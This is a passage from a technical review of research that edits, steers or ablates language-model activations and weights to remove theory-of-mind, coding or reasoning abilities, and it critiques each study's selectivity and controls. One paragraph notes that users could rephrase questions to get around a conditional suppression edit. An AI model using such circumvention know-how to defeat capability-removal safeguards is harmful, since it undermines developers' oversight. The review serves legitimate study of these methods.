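The control stories were meant to prevent this, but they mixed outdated photographs with plain descriptions in which nothing changes. The ordinary selection rule could therefore pick up units that respond to any change in the story. The stricter rule should have excluded many of these, because it also required each unit to distinguish belief stories from photograph stories. About half of the selected latent-belief units were the same under both rules. But entity tracking performance still fell the most under the stricter rule, so better control stories alone may not solve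 the problem.

The models might instead use the same units for both abilities. Sahin and colleagues found that belief answers depend partly on attention heads that track any mismatch with the world, which is consistent with this. If the units are shared, no choice of units would completely separate the two abilities, although a direction that combines many units still might.

### Changing a few sensitive weights

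Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, tried to find theory of mind in the weights instead. They tested 15 open models, from Llama-3.2-1B to Jamba-1.5-Mini, and scored each weight by how strongly it affects the answers to false-belief and matching true-belief stories. If $g_{ij}$ is the gradient of the loss on story $i$ with respect to weight $j$, the score is

$$F_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_{ij}^2.$$

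A high score means that a small change to the weight would change the model's answers a lot. In each matrix, the researchers selected the highest-scoring weights, then excluded those that also scored highest on ordinary web text. They replaced each weight still selected with the average of the other weights in the matrix. The selection was at most 0.005% of a matrix. In Llama-3-8B, it started from 0.003%, or about 500 weights in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

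They reported large drops in theory-of-mind scores, while changing the same number of random weights had almost no effect. However, their average score combines eight kinds of story, only two of which involve a false belief, and the result is different when those two are scored separately from the other six. The other six are controls in which the character knows the truth, for example because a bag has the correct label or somebody reports that the keys have moved.

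| Model | False-belief stories | True-belief controls | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 57.0% → 26.0% | 63.3% → 56.7% | 6.14 → 7.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.5% → 35.0% | 62.3% → 52.2% | 7.22 → 8.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.8% → 18.8% | 72.9% → 51.7% | 6.85 → 8.12 |
| Qwen2-7B | 38.8% → 38.8% | 73.3% → 50.8% | 7.14 → 7.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.5% → 33.8% | 46.2% → 39.6% | 7.46 → 8.20 |
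| Average of all models except Jamba | 40.9% → 32.2% | 62.7% → 50.0% | 9.79 → 10.75 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 67.3% → 67.8% | 60.0% → 62.0% | 7.77 → 7.67 |

On average, the false-belief and control scores both fell by about a fifth, and the control scores fell by more points. The false-belief score fell by more points than the control score in only five of the 14 models other than Jamba. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the false-belief score more than doubled. Scores fell by 8.4 points even on the simplest control, in which nobody moves the object.

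The edit looks most selective in Llama-3-8B, which lost 31 points on false beliefs and under 7 on the controls. But the model's perplexity also rose by 21%, four times the limit used in the GAPS experiments. The researchers tried up to 25 selection sizes per model and reported the one that lowered the theory-of-mind score most, so some of the reported drop is probably luck.

Wu and colleagues also found wider damage. The edited models were worse at repeating texts of up to 100 tokens word for word, especially long ones, and most scored lower on MMLU. Their scores fell more on questions about business ethics, logical fallacies and moral scenarios than on factual recall or school mathematics. The researchers see this as a sign that the weights matter for judgment related to theory of mind, but a model that has trouble repeating a text would also struggle with any question that depends on the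 text's details.

Their own explanation of the damage supports this reading. All the models except Jamba use rotary position embedding, which records word order by rotating pairs of coordinates in the vectors that attention heads compare. The angle depends on the token's position, so the comparison reflects how far apart two tokens are. The sensitive weights were concentrated in pairs that rotate slowly and carry especially large activations.

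Changing these weights also disturbed attention sinks. Many heads direct spare attention to the first token when nothing else is relevant. This requires the vector a head uses to search to point partly in the same direction as the first token's vector. Where sinks had shifted in Llama-3-8B, the edit widened the average angle between these vectors from 66.5 to 69.2 degrees and shortened them slightly, which together reduced the match by about a fifth. In layer 10, more than 30% of the sinks shifted, and heads began to attend to irrelevant tokens such as commas.

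Jamba does not use rotary position embedding, and no selection size lowered its average score. This fits the explanation, although one model with a different architecture is weak evidence.

A Stevens Institute of Technology news report on the August 2025 journal version quotes one of the researchers as saying that models use their tracking of word positions to form internal "beliefs". Position tracking may well be necessary for such inferences, but it is also necessary for most other reading. Random weights are a weak control for testing whether the selected weights are specific to social reasoning, because most weights matter little for any task. A fairer control would select weights in the same way for another task, such as finding an object in a plain description, and check whether changing them harms false-belief answers less.

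### Steering towards the right belief

Editing a model's activations along contrast-pair directions can substantially improve its answers about what characters believe. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues tested this in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024), using 12 Llama 2 and Pythia models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The test stories came from BigToM, in which somebody changes something and the main character may or may not notice. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The model is asked which milk Noor believes is in the pitcher.

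The steering vector was a difference in means computed from an answer contrast, and it was added to the residual stream at one layer. The table gives accuracy before and after steering on the type of question used to build the vector. "Both" means the model answered correctly in both versions of a story. Guessing would score about 50% on each version and, if the guesses were independent, 25% on both.

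| Model | Noor sees the swap | Noor misses the swap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 84% → 97% | 56% → 94% | 47% → 91% |
| Llama-2-70B | 90% → 99% | 87% → 97% | 78% → 95% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 56% → 70% | 56% → 72% | 55% → 57% |
| Pythia-12B | 44% → 54% | 44% → 64% | 44% → 54% |

The result for Llama-2-13B-chat is the most convincing, because one layer and one strength produced all three of its scores. Its true-belief and false-belief scores both rose, whereas simply pushing the model towards the original milk would have raised the false-belief score and lowered the true-belief score. At other settings, the same vector also raised accuracy on both versions of two other kinds of question, from 38% to 54% when the model had to predict an action from what the character saw, and from 31% to 87% when it had to infer a belief from an action.

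Some of the other gains are less impressive than they look, because scores in the same table row often come from edits at different layers and strengths. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 70% and 72% on the two versions using different settings for each, but its best score on both together was only 57%.

Several unedited models, including Pythia-12B, scored exactly 44% on every version of all three kinds of question. A model that always chose the same option would produce this pattern. An older method that steers selected attention heads raised several of these models to exactly 54% on every version, but they may only have switched to another fixed answer.

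There is also little evidence about side effects. Bortoletto and colleagues report that steering did not harm a control task in which the event in the story is irrelevant, such as a musician starting to play. But for all 12 models, the control scores before and after steering are identical to the true-belief scores, and the settings are identical too. The table may repeat the true-belief results by mistake. Even if the table is correct, the control is another question about a belief, so it doesn't measure steering's effect on entity tracking, mathematics or writing.

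The probes suggest that a suppression edit might have to act in the middle layers, where the character's belief first became readable. The probes could read the facts of the story almost perfectly from the early layers. Even neutral changes to the prompt, such as random tokens before the belief statement, made the character's belief harder to read, so an edit fitted to one prompt format might miss the same information in another.

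### A gain that stays below chance

In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2026) applied the same method to Gemma-3-4B to study what changes inside the model when steering helps. They built vectors for layers 14 to 30 from 752 contrast pairs, half with false beliefs and half with true ones, and tested the model on 1,000 false-belief stories from BigToM. With steering, accuracy rose from 32.5% to 46.7%.

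Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The unedited model chose the wrong answer two thirds of the time, probably because it mostly named what was really in the pitcher. Steering corrected 217 answers but made 75 right answers wrong, a net gain of 142. This raised the score to 46.7%, which is closer to chance but, with 1,000 questions, still about two standard errors below it.

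A below-chance score can rise without any improvement in reasoning. Anything that makes the model's answers more random will move the score towards 50%, so steering with a random direction might also have raised it, but Chulo and Joshi report no such control. If steering only weakened the model's preference for naming the real contents, accuracy would rise on false-belief stories and fall on true-belief stories, but they report scores only for the false-belief stories.

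They also trained probes for 45 mental activities on short first-person texts that Gemma had written. For each probe, they counted the layers from 10 to 20 in which it detected its activity. With steering, the probe for perceiving emotions responded in 1.73 more layers on average, while the one for questioning an assumption responded in 1.24 fewer. They conclude that emotional processing, rather than analysis, mediates successful theory of mind.

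The experiment does not establish that emotional signals cause the gain, because they may rise along with whatever changes the answers. One test would be to steer towards the correct belief while holding the emotional directions at their original values, and see whether the gain disappears. The result still points to a risk for suppression: if directions for belief and emotion overlap, subtracting the belief directions could damage the model's ability to recognise feelings.

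### Training the early layers

Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, describe their method as activation steering, but it changes weights and does not use a contrast-pair direction. They worked with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on conversations in which people negotiate over food, water and firewood or try to persuade each other. Their method uses two copies of the model:

1. The first copy reads the conversation, and the researchers take its activations at an early layer.
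2. They insert these activations into the second copy, which has to answer a question such as how much each person wants the firewood.
3. They compare its answer with the correct one and pass the error back through the second copy, which stays frozen, to the first.
4. They adjust small additions to the first copy's early layers to reduce the error.

After training, the second copy receives the improved activations and writes the next line of the conversation. In a test on 100 negotiation dialogues, human judges rated Llama's responses from 0 to 1. Its score for social reasoning rose from 0.165 to 0.485, coherence from 0.430 to 0.580 and negotiation strategy from 0.460 to 0.595. Training additions in all layers of the second copy, as well as in the early layers of the first, gave nearly the same strategy score (0.560) but a social reasoning score of only 0.310.

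Training a model to infer what people want also made it a better negotiator, as one would expect if strategic behaviour depends on theory of mind. But its replies also became more coherent, and the training used labelled negotiation data, so the model may have learned about these conversations in general. The experiment therefore can't show that suppressing the model's ability to infer what people want would remove its negotiating skill.

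Li and colleagues chose the early layers because the second copy answered best when it received activations from them. Llama's accuracy at naming the first negotiator's desires, for instance, was 40.8% with activations from layer 2 and 2.4% with activations from layer 24. They take this to mean that theory of mind is mainly in the early layers.

A simpler explanation is that activations from the earliest layers still contain nearly all the original words, so the second copy can work out the desires itself. It scored 37.4% with activations from the first layer and 39.8% in the unmodified baseline. Later activations are harder for it to use because the first copy has already transformed them. High accuracy from an early layer therefore shows that the necessary information is present, but the model may not have made the inference yet. This would also reconcile the result with that of Bortoletto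 and colleagues, who found characters' beliefs only in the middle layers using linear probes, which can do little inference of their own. A suppression edit in the early layers could damage how the model reads the text.

One could try to reverse the method by training the early layers to make the second copy fail. Rewarding wrong answers would risk repeating the problem in the SCALPEL experiments, where the model seemed to learn to prefer the wrong answer. A better objective would reward equal probabilities for every possible desire, while keeping answers to factual questions about the same conversation unchanged.

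### The experiment that is still missing

No published study appears to have used subtraction, directional ablation and linear erasure to remove social reasoning and reported selectivity for all three. The closest result with a contrast-pair direction comes from Kouwenhoven and colleagues, who subtracted a "think" vector and found fewer correct belief answers. But the word "thinks" by itself pushes OLMo models towards the place where the object is not, which is the right answer in false-belief stories. Subtracting the vector may have weakened this push and left the models' inference about beliefs intact. Testing this would require subtracting the vector in true-belief stories too, where weakening the push should raise the score.

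Bortoletto and colleagues helped models give the correct answer by adding a steering vector, but this doesn't show whether the models need the vector's direction. Because the vector comes from a contrast between answers, subtracting it might only make the models avoid the correct one. Directional ablation would be a more direct test. It might have little effect on how the models infer the character's belief if they do that elsewhere and use the direction only to favour correct answers.

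BigToM already has the mix of true and false beliefs needed for linear erasure. A researcher could erase Noor's belief about the milk in both the true-belief and false-belief versions of her story, then check whether the model can still say which milk is really in the pitcher.

Given the ablation results, the protected tests for all three edits should include entity tracking from the start. An edit that lowers false-belief scores by 30 points and entity tracking by 25 has mostly damaged the model's ability to track where things are.

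## Mechanisms that social reasoning shares with other tasks

If a model uses the same component for two abilities, disabling that component damages both. Better contrast pairs can't change this, so the model's structure limits how selective an edit can be. The loss of entity tracking in the ablation experiments was a possible sign of such sharing. Studies that trace the steps by which models answer false-belief questions have found that models also use many of the same components for tasks that don't involve reasoning about minds.

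### Why shared parts limit selectivity

Let $m_k$ be how strongly a model prefers the right answer on task $k$. Suppose this preference comes from a signal $s$ that several tasks use and a signal $t_k$ that only task $k$ uses:

$$m_k = a_k\,s + c_k\,t_k.$$

Setting $s$ to zero lowers $m_k$ on every task that relies on $s$. A weaker edit reduces all these losses in the same proportion, so it does less damage to the protected tasks only by also having less effect on the target. An edit that affects only false-belief questions has to remove $t_{\text{belief}}$, which helps only if that signal contributes much to the answer.

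A researcher could avoid the problem by removing $s$ only when a prompt concerns somebody's belief, using a conditional method like that of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues. Python questions would be easy to spare because code looks nothing like a story. But the shared part would still work on all other prompts, so users could get around the edit by rephrasing their question. Instead of asking where Tom will look for his keys, they could ask where the keys would appear in a photograph taken as he left.

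The amount of sharing researchers find depends on the size of the parts they examine. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared the attention heads GPT-2 Medium uses to work out which person in a sentence receives something with those it uses to name an object's colour. About 78% of the heads were the same.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether such overlap matters. For six tasks, including addition and school science questions, they found the heads and MLP blocks that each of five models relied on most and set their outputs to zero. Disabling a task's own components lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than disabling another task's components did, depending on how they chose the components. With individual MLP neurons, the difference was 27 to 29 points. However, only about 4% of the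 neurons that mattered for a typical example recurred across the task's examples, so a fixed set of neurons misses most of what the model uses. They add that their results apply less directly to edits along directions, since one component can write along many directions.

### Swapping one head's output between matched prompts

The most direct evidence on false beliefs comes from the November 2026 study by Sahin and colleagues, which mainly used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. The model must say where Alice would go to find it. In the matched story, the truck starts on Juniper Lane and Alice watches Bob move it to Elm Avenue. The right answer is Elm Avenue both times, but Alice's belief is out of date only in the first story.

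The researchers ran the model on the matched story and saved the output of one attention head at the last token. They then ran the original story and replaced that head's output with the saved one. If the head carries the answer, nothing should change, because both answers are Elm Avenue. If it signals whether the belief is out of date, the model should treat Alice's belief as current, and its answer should shift towards Juniper Lane, where the truck is. Copying the answer from the matched story could not cause this shift, because Juniper Lane is the wrong answer to both stories.

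They scored each head by how far the swap moved the model towards the predicted answer:

$$\text{score} = \big(f'[y_{\text{predicted}}] - f'[y_{\text{correct}}]\big) - \big(f[y_{\text{predicted}}] - f[y_{\text{correct}}]\big).$$

Here $f$ and $f'$ are the logits before and after the swap. If the correct street led by 6 logits before the swap and by 2 after it, the head scores 4.

Besides these pairs and the ones that change only the answer, the researchers used pairs that change both, again for beliefs, photographs and Python lists. The belief and photograph versions used three stories, about a food truck, a hair colour and a library book.

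### Heads that detect a mismatch and heads that fetch the answer

Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers with 40 heads each. The heads that responded to whether a belief was out of date were mostly in layers 29 to 35. Sahin and colleagues call these divergence heads, because they signal that a representation no longer matches the world. The heads that responded to a change of answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. These are retrieval heads, which fetch the answer from the story. Across all 1,920 heads, the scores for these two responses correlated at only 0.21.

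The two effects are nearly additive. When a pair differed in both the belief's status and the answer, the sum of a head's two separate scores had a correlation of 0.98 with its combined score. The correlation was 0.81 for the divergence scores alone and 0.72 for the answer scores alone. In Gemma-2-27B-it, the correlation for the sum was 0.99.

Neither group of heads is specific to beliefs. The divergence scores for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with those for photographs and at 0.87 with those for Python. The retrieval scores for beliefs correlated at 0.91 with those from plain stories where the only question was where something was. Disabling the retrieval heads would therefore probably damage the model's ability to answer ordinary questions about where things are.

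In the stories, the outdated answer was always the first place mentioned, so the earlier heads might have been tracking position instead of divergence. The researchers used Python lists to separate the two. When they matched the position of the correct answer in the text, swapping the heads' outputs still had about 90% to 99% of its usual effect.

### Transfer between beliefs, photographs and code

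Even if the same heads matter in two tasks, they could carry different information in each. Sahin and colleagues tested this by steering 22 divergence heads. For each head and task, they computed the difference between the head's average outputs on up-to-date and out-of-date prompts. They then took the direction of this difference in one task, scaled it to the size of the difference in the task being tested, and added it to the head's output there. They measured the effect as how much more this shifted the model from the right answer towards the alternative than a random direction of the same length did.

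| Questions tested | Belief direction | Photograph direction | Python direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 20.9 logits (100%) | 23.2 logits (111%) | 15.6 logits (75%) |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Python lists | 36% | 39% | 100% |

Each percentage is relative to the shift from the task's own direction. On belief questions, the photograph direction did slightly better than the belief direction, even though the researchers had computed the belief direction from the test prompts. Assigning the directions to the wrong heads reduced the effect to within 1 logit of zero.

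Transfer was weaker the other way. The belief direction had about two thirds of the full effect on photographs and about a third on Python, so each task also seems to use some information of its own. An edit along the belief direction might therefore harm code less than it harms photograph questions. But removing everything the belief direction shares with photographs might leave little that affects beliefs.

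These experiments show that the directions can change the model's answers, but not that the directions are necessary for the model to answer. Even a large shift in logits may leave an answer unchanged if the right answer's logit started far above the others.

### Did the edit leave other prompts alone?

A separate experiment edited the residual stream, which is closer to the suppression edits discussed so far. Sahin and colleagues computed the average activation on false-belief prompts minus the average on true-belief prompts, at the last token after layer 41. They added or subtracted four times this difference and tested the model on 225 new prompts of each kind. The table shows the share of correct answers for these edits and for control edits of the same size.

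| Direction | False-belief prompts, direction subtracted | True-belief prompts, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 96.9% | 92.9% |
| False belief minus true belief | 94.2% | 64.4% |
| Random | 94.7% | 85.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 92.0% | 78.2% |
| From heads outside the selected set | 93.3% | 97.8% |

Subtracting the direction, the natural way to suppress false-belief reasoning, barely changed the answers and did no better than the controls. The edit did change the model's internal state. Before it, 26 retrieval heads gave 11.5% of their attention to the old location and 3.5% to the current one, and afterwards they attended more to the current one. The preference for the right answer fell by 13.5 logits on average, but the model still chose that answer 94.2% of the time. At twice the strength, more answers switched to the other location, but almost a third named neither.

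Restoring the retrieval heads' original search vectors reversed only 21% of the shift in logits on false-belief prompts, compared with 58% on true-belief prompts. The edit must therefore also have affected the answer by other routes.

The evidence that the edit is selective comes from 225 prompts without beliefs, covering facts, arithmetic, language and code. The model's most probable next token stayed the same on 98.7% of them when the researchers added the direction and on 91.1% when they subtracted it. Addition looks fairly selective, since it lowered true-belief accuracy by 28.5 points. Subtraction does not look selective, because it changed the top token on 20 of the 225 general prompts but reduced the number of correct false-belief answers by only about six.

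These general prompts are also unlikely to test the abilities most at risk, because a sum or a factual question rarely requires a model to distinguish an old value from a current one. Questions about an object's location come closer to requiring this, and adding the direction reduced performance on them much more. On 225 simple location prompts that didn't involve beliefs, the average probability of the correct answer fell from 0.900 to 0.634.

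Adding the direction also lowered accuracy on false-belief prompts, from 96.9% to 83.1%, although it should have pushed the model towards the right answer. Some of the damage therefore came from disturbing the activations rather than from changing the divergence signal. The researchers edited activations only at the last token of the prompt and measured only the next token, so editing at every token could do more harm.

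### How a model looks back for the answer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe the retrieval step in more detail. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. Llama-3-70B-Instruct appears to answer in four steps:

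1. It marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first object and beer the first drink.
2. It copies the marks for Bob and the bottle to the token "beer", where they serve as an address. The mark "first drink" is stored beside them as the payload, the information to fetch later.
3. When it reads the question, it copies the same marks for Bob and the bottle to the last token, where they serve as a pointer. An attention head matches the pointer to the address and brings back "first drink".
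4. It uses "first drink" as a new pointer to fetch the word "beer".

Steps 3 and 4 are both lookbacks. In each, the model copies one piece of information to two places so that attention can later connect them. If $q$ is the vector computed from the pointer and $k_j$ the one computed from the address at token $j$, the head's attention to that token is proportional to

$$\exp\!\big(q^\top k_j/\sqrt{d}\big),$$

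where $d$ is the length of the vectors. A good match makes this number large, and the head then copies the payload from that token.

To test the last step, Prakash and colleagues used one story whose answer was "coffee" and another, with different drinks in a different order, whose answer was "tea". They copied the activation at the last token from the "tea" run into the "coffee" run. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the activation already held the word itself. Copying between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", which was wrong for both stories. At those layers the activation held only a marker for "first drink", and the model used it to look up the first drink in the "coffee" story, which was beer.

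These two lookbacks don't require the subject to have a mind, so a model could use them equally well to say what a box contains. This may be why performance on entity tracking fell when Tsvilodub and colleagues disabled units chosen for theory of mind.

A third lookback, the visibility lookback, applies when a sentence in the story states that one character can see what another does. The model marks this relation at that sentence. At later tokens, it uses the mark to retrieve information about the observed character and update the belief it attributes to the observer. This lookback is closer to social reasoning because it concerns what a person could have perceived.

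Sahin and colleagues suggest that their divergence signal works with lookbacks. The signal would select the stored value or the current one, and a lookback would then find the word. If so, editing the divergence signal would affect how the model handles any information that can go out of date, and editing the lookbacks would affect an even wider range of tasks.

Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. They also found signs of it in Llama-3-70B on BigToM stories. These signs appeared at similar layers but in different directions of activation space, so an edit made for one set of stories may not work on the other.

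### Signs of parts specific to beliefs

Some evidence points to more separation. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They trained a search for small sets of directions that would change the answer when swapped between prompts.

One set of directions encodes the colour, whether it is the believed one or the real one. Swapping directions trained on belief questions had 87% to 95% as much effect on questions about reality. At the end of the question, other directions, called routers, select which colour the model reports. The router for beliefs was nearly perpendicular to the one for reality.

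In OLMo-2-7B, projecting out the belief router lowered the share of correct belief answers from 95.6% to zero, and projecting out the reality router lowered the share of correct reality answers from 100% to 2.2%. For each type of question, removing the other router or eight random dimensions had almost no effect. This is better evidence for a selective edit than Sahin and colleagues' general prompts provide, because the protected questions concerned the same cup in the same text.

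The edited model may still have retained the belief, though. Its answers moved towards the real colour, but the edit did not change the stored colours, so the information was probably still available through another route in the model. The experiment also used sentences that stated each belief outright, so it tested whether the model could report a belief rather than infer one.

The belief router may not be specific to beliefs either. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) trained directions on one kind of context and tested them on others, in three models of about 3 billion parameters. Directions trained on beliefs, fiction, the past or counterfactual situations also worked on the others, with transfer of 0.71 to 0.89. An edit could therefore separate what Anna believes from what is true and still damage the model's ability to say what colour the cup was yesterday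 or in a film.

*Mechanist* (2026) reports a few "belief heads" in Pythia models, including one in layer 4 of Pythia-1B, and finds that disabling random heads changes little. Random heads, like the random weights in Wu and colleagues' experiment, are a weak control for whether the belief heads are specific to beliefs, because the divergence heads in Qwen would probably pass the same test. Disabling the belief heads and then asking the models about photographs would be more informative.

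### Where a belief-specific step could remain

Sahin and colleagues do not rule out circuits that serve only beliefs. They swapped heads at the last token of the prompt, when the model may already have computed whether the belief was out of date. The three tasks require different inferences to reach that point. The model has to detect that Alice drove away before the truck moved, the order of events for a photograph, and the difference between `b = a.copy()` and `b = a` in Python. The tasks could use separate mechanisms for these inferences and share only the resulting signal.

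If so, the best place for a selective edit would be earlier in the text, where the model computes who saw what. The visibility lookback is a plausible target. In Llama-3-70B, swapping activations at the sentence about visibility changed the answer only up to about layer 23, so an edit there would have to act before the information moves to later tokens. Such an edit might still damage the model's ability to infer what people can see, which is a separate part of theory of mind in the ATOMS framework.

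The evidence for sharing also covers only a narrow range of social reasoning. Sahin and colleagues tested only simple stories in which one thing changes once, and did not test beliefs about other people's beliefs, intentions or desires. They examined two models and steered only one of them. Their results give reason to expect similar sharing only where a task depends on noticing that two states of affairs differ. Recognising that somebody is jealous may not depend on this, so the findings about the divergence heads don't show whether an edit could remove that ability selectively.

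## Interventions on coding and logical reasoning

Social reasoning is hard to remove by itself, partly because models also use the components involved for entity tracking and other tasks in which information goes out of date. Experiments on coding and logical reasoning can show whether other capabilities have the same problem. These skills are also easier to score, because researchers can check whether a program passes its tests or an argument is valid.

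### Steering Llama 2 away from code

One of the first attempts to steer a model away from a broad skill came from van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*. They ran Llama 2 7B Chat on 5,000 samples of code and 5,000 samples of other text from the Pile, a large collection of internet data. They averaged the residual stream at the last token of each sample and steered with the difference:

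$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\mu_{\text{text}} - \mu_{\text{code}}).$$

They measured the effect by checking how often the model's top next-token prediction was correct on 500,000 tokens of code and 500,000 tokens of text.

At most layers, the edits reduced accuracy more on code than on text. A strong edit at layer 15 cut the model's usual accuracy by 40% on code and 20% on text, a 2 to 1 ratio of intended to unintended damage. Gentler steering cut it by 10% and 3%, a ratio of about 3 to 1. As a control, the researchers shuffled each vector's coordinates, which preserves its length but changes its direction. The shuffled vectors did about as badly as the real ones did at their worst layers.

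The researchers had expected a broad skill such as coding to be harder to remove than a narrow one, because it might combine many smaller skills with different directions. But when they repeated the experiment with Python alone, the trade-off was about the same. They suggest that Python may have made up much of the code in Llama 2's training data, in which case the two experiments targeted nearly the same skill.

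Steering at layer 0 made the model better at predicting code. The researchers tentatively suggest that it reduces copy suppression, in which later attention heads lower the score of a token that earlier layers predict and that has already appeared in the text. Steering might prevent this by removing the early prediction. Code often repeats variable names, so less suppression could help, but nobody has confirmed this explanation.

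Like other task contrasts, this one may mostly capture the type of text. Steering could then make the model predict prose in the middle of a program without affecting its ability to write one. Next-token accuracy can't show whether that ability is affected, because the tokens the model now gets wrong might be indentation and names, which can often change without harm, or the few tokens that determine whether a program runs. Van der Weij and colleagues themselves doubt that a 20% drop in this measure would make a model with dangerous coding skills any safer.

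*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes attempts to train away a model's ability to write Perl, tested with 33 problems and automatic tests of the resulting code. The likelihood of the right tokens did not reliably track whether the programs worked, which is a reason to run the programs instead of relying on likelihood. One training method reduced the Perl score sharply in a single step, and at later checkpoints the pass rate for Bash, a related language, had fallen by 20 to 25 percentage points, exceeding the limit of 10.

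### Removing the weights that matter for code

Van der Weij and colleagues noted that an existing method of pruning the model removed coding more selectively than their steering did. More recent work has also had stronger effects by changing weights. Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, scored each weight $\theta_j$ by

$$I_j = \sum_{d}\,\lvert \theta_j\, g_{j,d}\rvert,$$

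where $g_{j,d}$ is the gradient of the prediction loss, summed over the samples in programming language $d$. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They took the highest-scoring weights for code, excluded those that also scored highest on Wikipedia articles, and set the rest to zero. The control zeroed equally many other weights of similar size in the same matrices.

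The table shows accuracy before and after an edit based on the top 0.5% of weights, with the control in brackets. HumanEval has 164 Python problems.

| Model | HumanEval | GSM8K (school mathematics) | HellaSwag (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8% → 0% (59.8%) | 81.5% → 18.0% (74.5%) | 78.6% → 68.4% (77.8%) |
| Mistral-7B | 38.4% → 0% (32.3%) | 54.0% → 32.0% (39.0%) | 82.4% → 80.8% (80.4%) |
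| Llama-3.2-3B | 48.8% → 0% (47.0%) | 68.5% → 55.5% (63.5%) | 69.2% → 67.4% (66.6%) |

Coding scores fell to zero in all three models, but the drop in mathematics scores varied widely. With mathematics as the protected test, selectivity was 26 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 71 for Mistral and 85 for Llama-3.2-3B. Removing the last few points of the coding score was especially damaging to mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B. An edit half the size of the one that brought coding to zero cut HumanEval to 3.7% and left GSM8K at 47.5%.

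Part of the damage to mathematics may come from how the researchers chose the weights. They excluded weights that matter for encyclopedia prose, which contains few calculations, so the procedure did not protect mathematics. Excluding weights that matter for worked calculations might help, unless the model uses the same weights for both skills. The intervention also damaged general language ability, raising perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.29 to 15.25 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 9.43 for the control.

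The code samples covered ten programming languages but not Python, yet the edit eliminated Python. This suggests that the model uses many of the same representations for different languages, which would also explain why steering away from Python and steering away from coding in general gave such similar results. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) reports the same kind of overlap between neurons, so an edit that targets one language can still affect others. Switching off neurons specific to C++ reduced performance in Java by 35.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and by 23.6% in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Switching off Python neurons reduced JavaScript performance by 77.6% in the Llama model but made almost no difference in the Qwen model. In Llama, switching off JavaScript neurons improved performance in Python.

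### A direction between reasoning and recall

*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou et al., 2025) identifies a candidate direction for logical reasoning by contrasting questions that need reasoning with questions that mostly need memory. GPT-4o scored each question in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 0 for pure recall to 1 for multi-step reasoning, and the researchers split the questions at 0.5. They call the resulting difference-in-means vectors linear reasoning features, or LiReFs.

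They added the vector for reasoning questions and subtracted it for memory questions, choosing the strength separately for each dataset. The table shows the accuracy of four base models before and after this intervention. PopQA consists of factual questions about people, places and works.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, memory (subtract) | PopQA (subtract) | MMLU-Pro, reasoning (add) | GSM8K (add) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
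| Llama 3 8B | 41.1% → 48.3% | 33.4% → 35.6% | 24.2% → 33.5% | 49.0% → 53.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37.5% → 50.1% | 29.2% → 30.3% | 29.2% → 44.7% | 61.9% → 63.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8% → 43.6% | 30.1% → 30.9% | 20.8% → 21.7% | 35.1% → 36.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19.4% → 25.0% | 19.2% → 20.1% | 11.3% → 16.5% | 11.5% → 12.3% |

The gains on MMLU-Pro were much larger than those on PopQA and GSM8K, except in Mistral's reasoning scores, so they may be partly due to MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice format. Testing a random direction, tuned the same way for each dataset, would show how much of the gain comes from tuning alone.

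Subtracting the vector on reasoning questions is closer to a suppression test. Hong and colleagues tested this on GSM8K and on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers and other details in GSM8K problems. Accuracy fell more on the altered problems than on the originals, and mild subtraction slightly improved accuracy on GSM8K. They conclude that the models had probably seen GSM8K in training and could answer some of it from memory. Accuracy on the half of MMLU-Pro that tests memory rose as they subtracted more.

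The improvement in recall suggests that the direction switches the model between working out an answer and retrieving one. If the direction only carried the ability to reason, removing it should leave recall about the same. Improved recall makes more sense if the unedited model sometimes tries to work out an answer that it could have retrieved. In one of the researchers' examples, Llama 3 8B used a formula to argue that a sound of four times the frequency travels at a quarter of the speed. After the edit, it correctly answered that the speed doesn't depend on frequency. The model already had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it, so the edit seems to have changed how the model tends to answer.

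Other evidence for the switch is weaker than it looks. The researchers collected 184 MMLU-Pro questions that Llama 3 8B got wrong and whose activations lay on the wrong side of the boundary for their type. Moving the activations to the other side raised accuracy from 0% to 21%. But accuracy could only rise, because the model had missed every question in the set. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so replacing each wrong answer with a random alternative would score about 11%.

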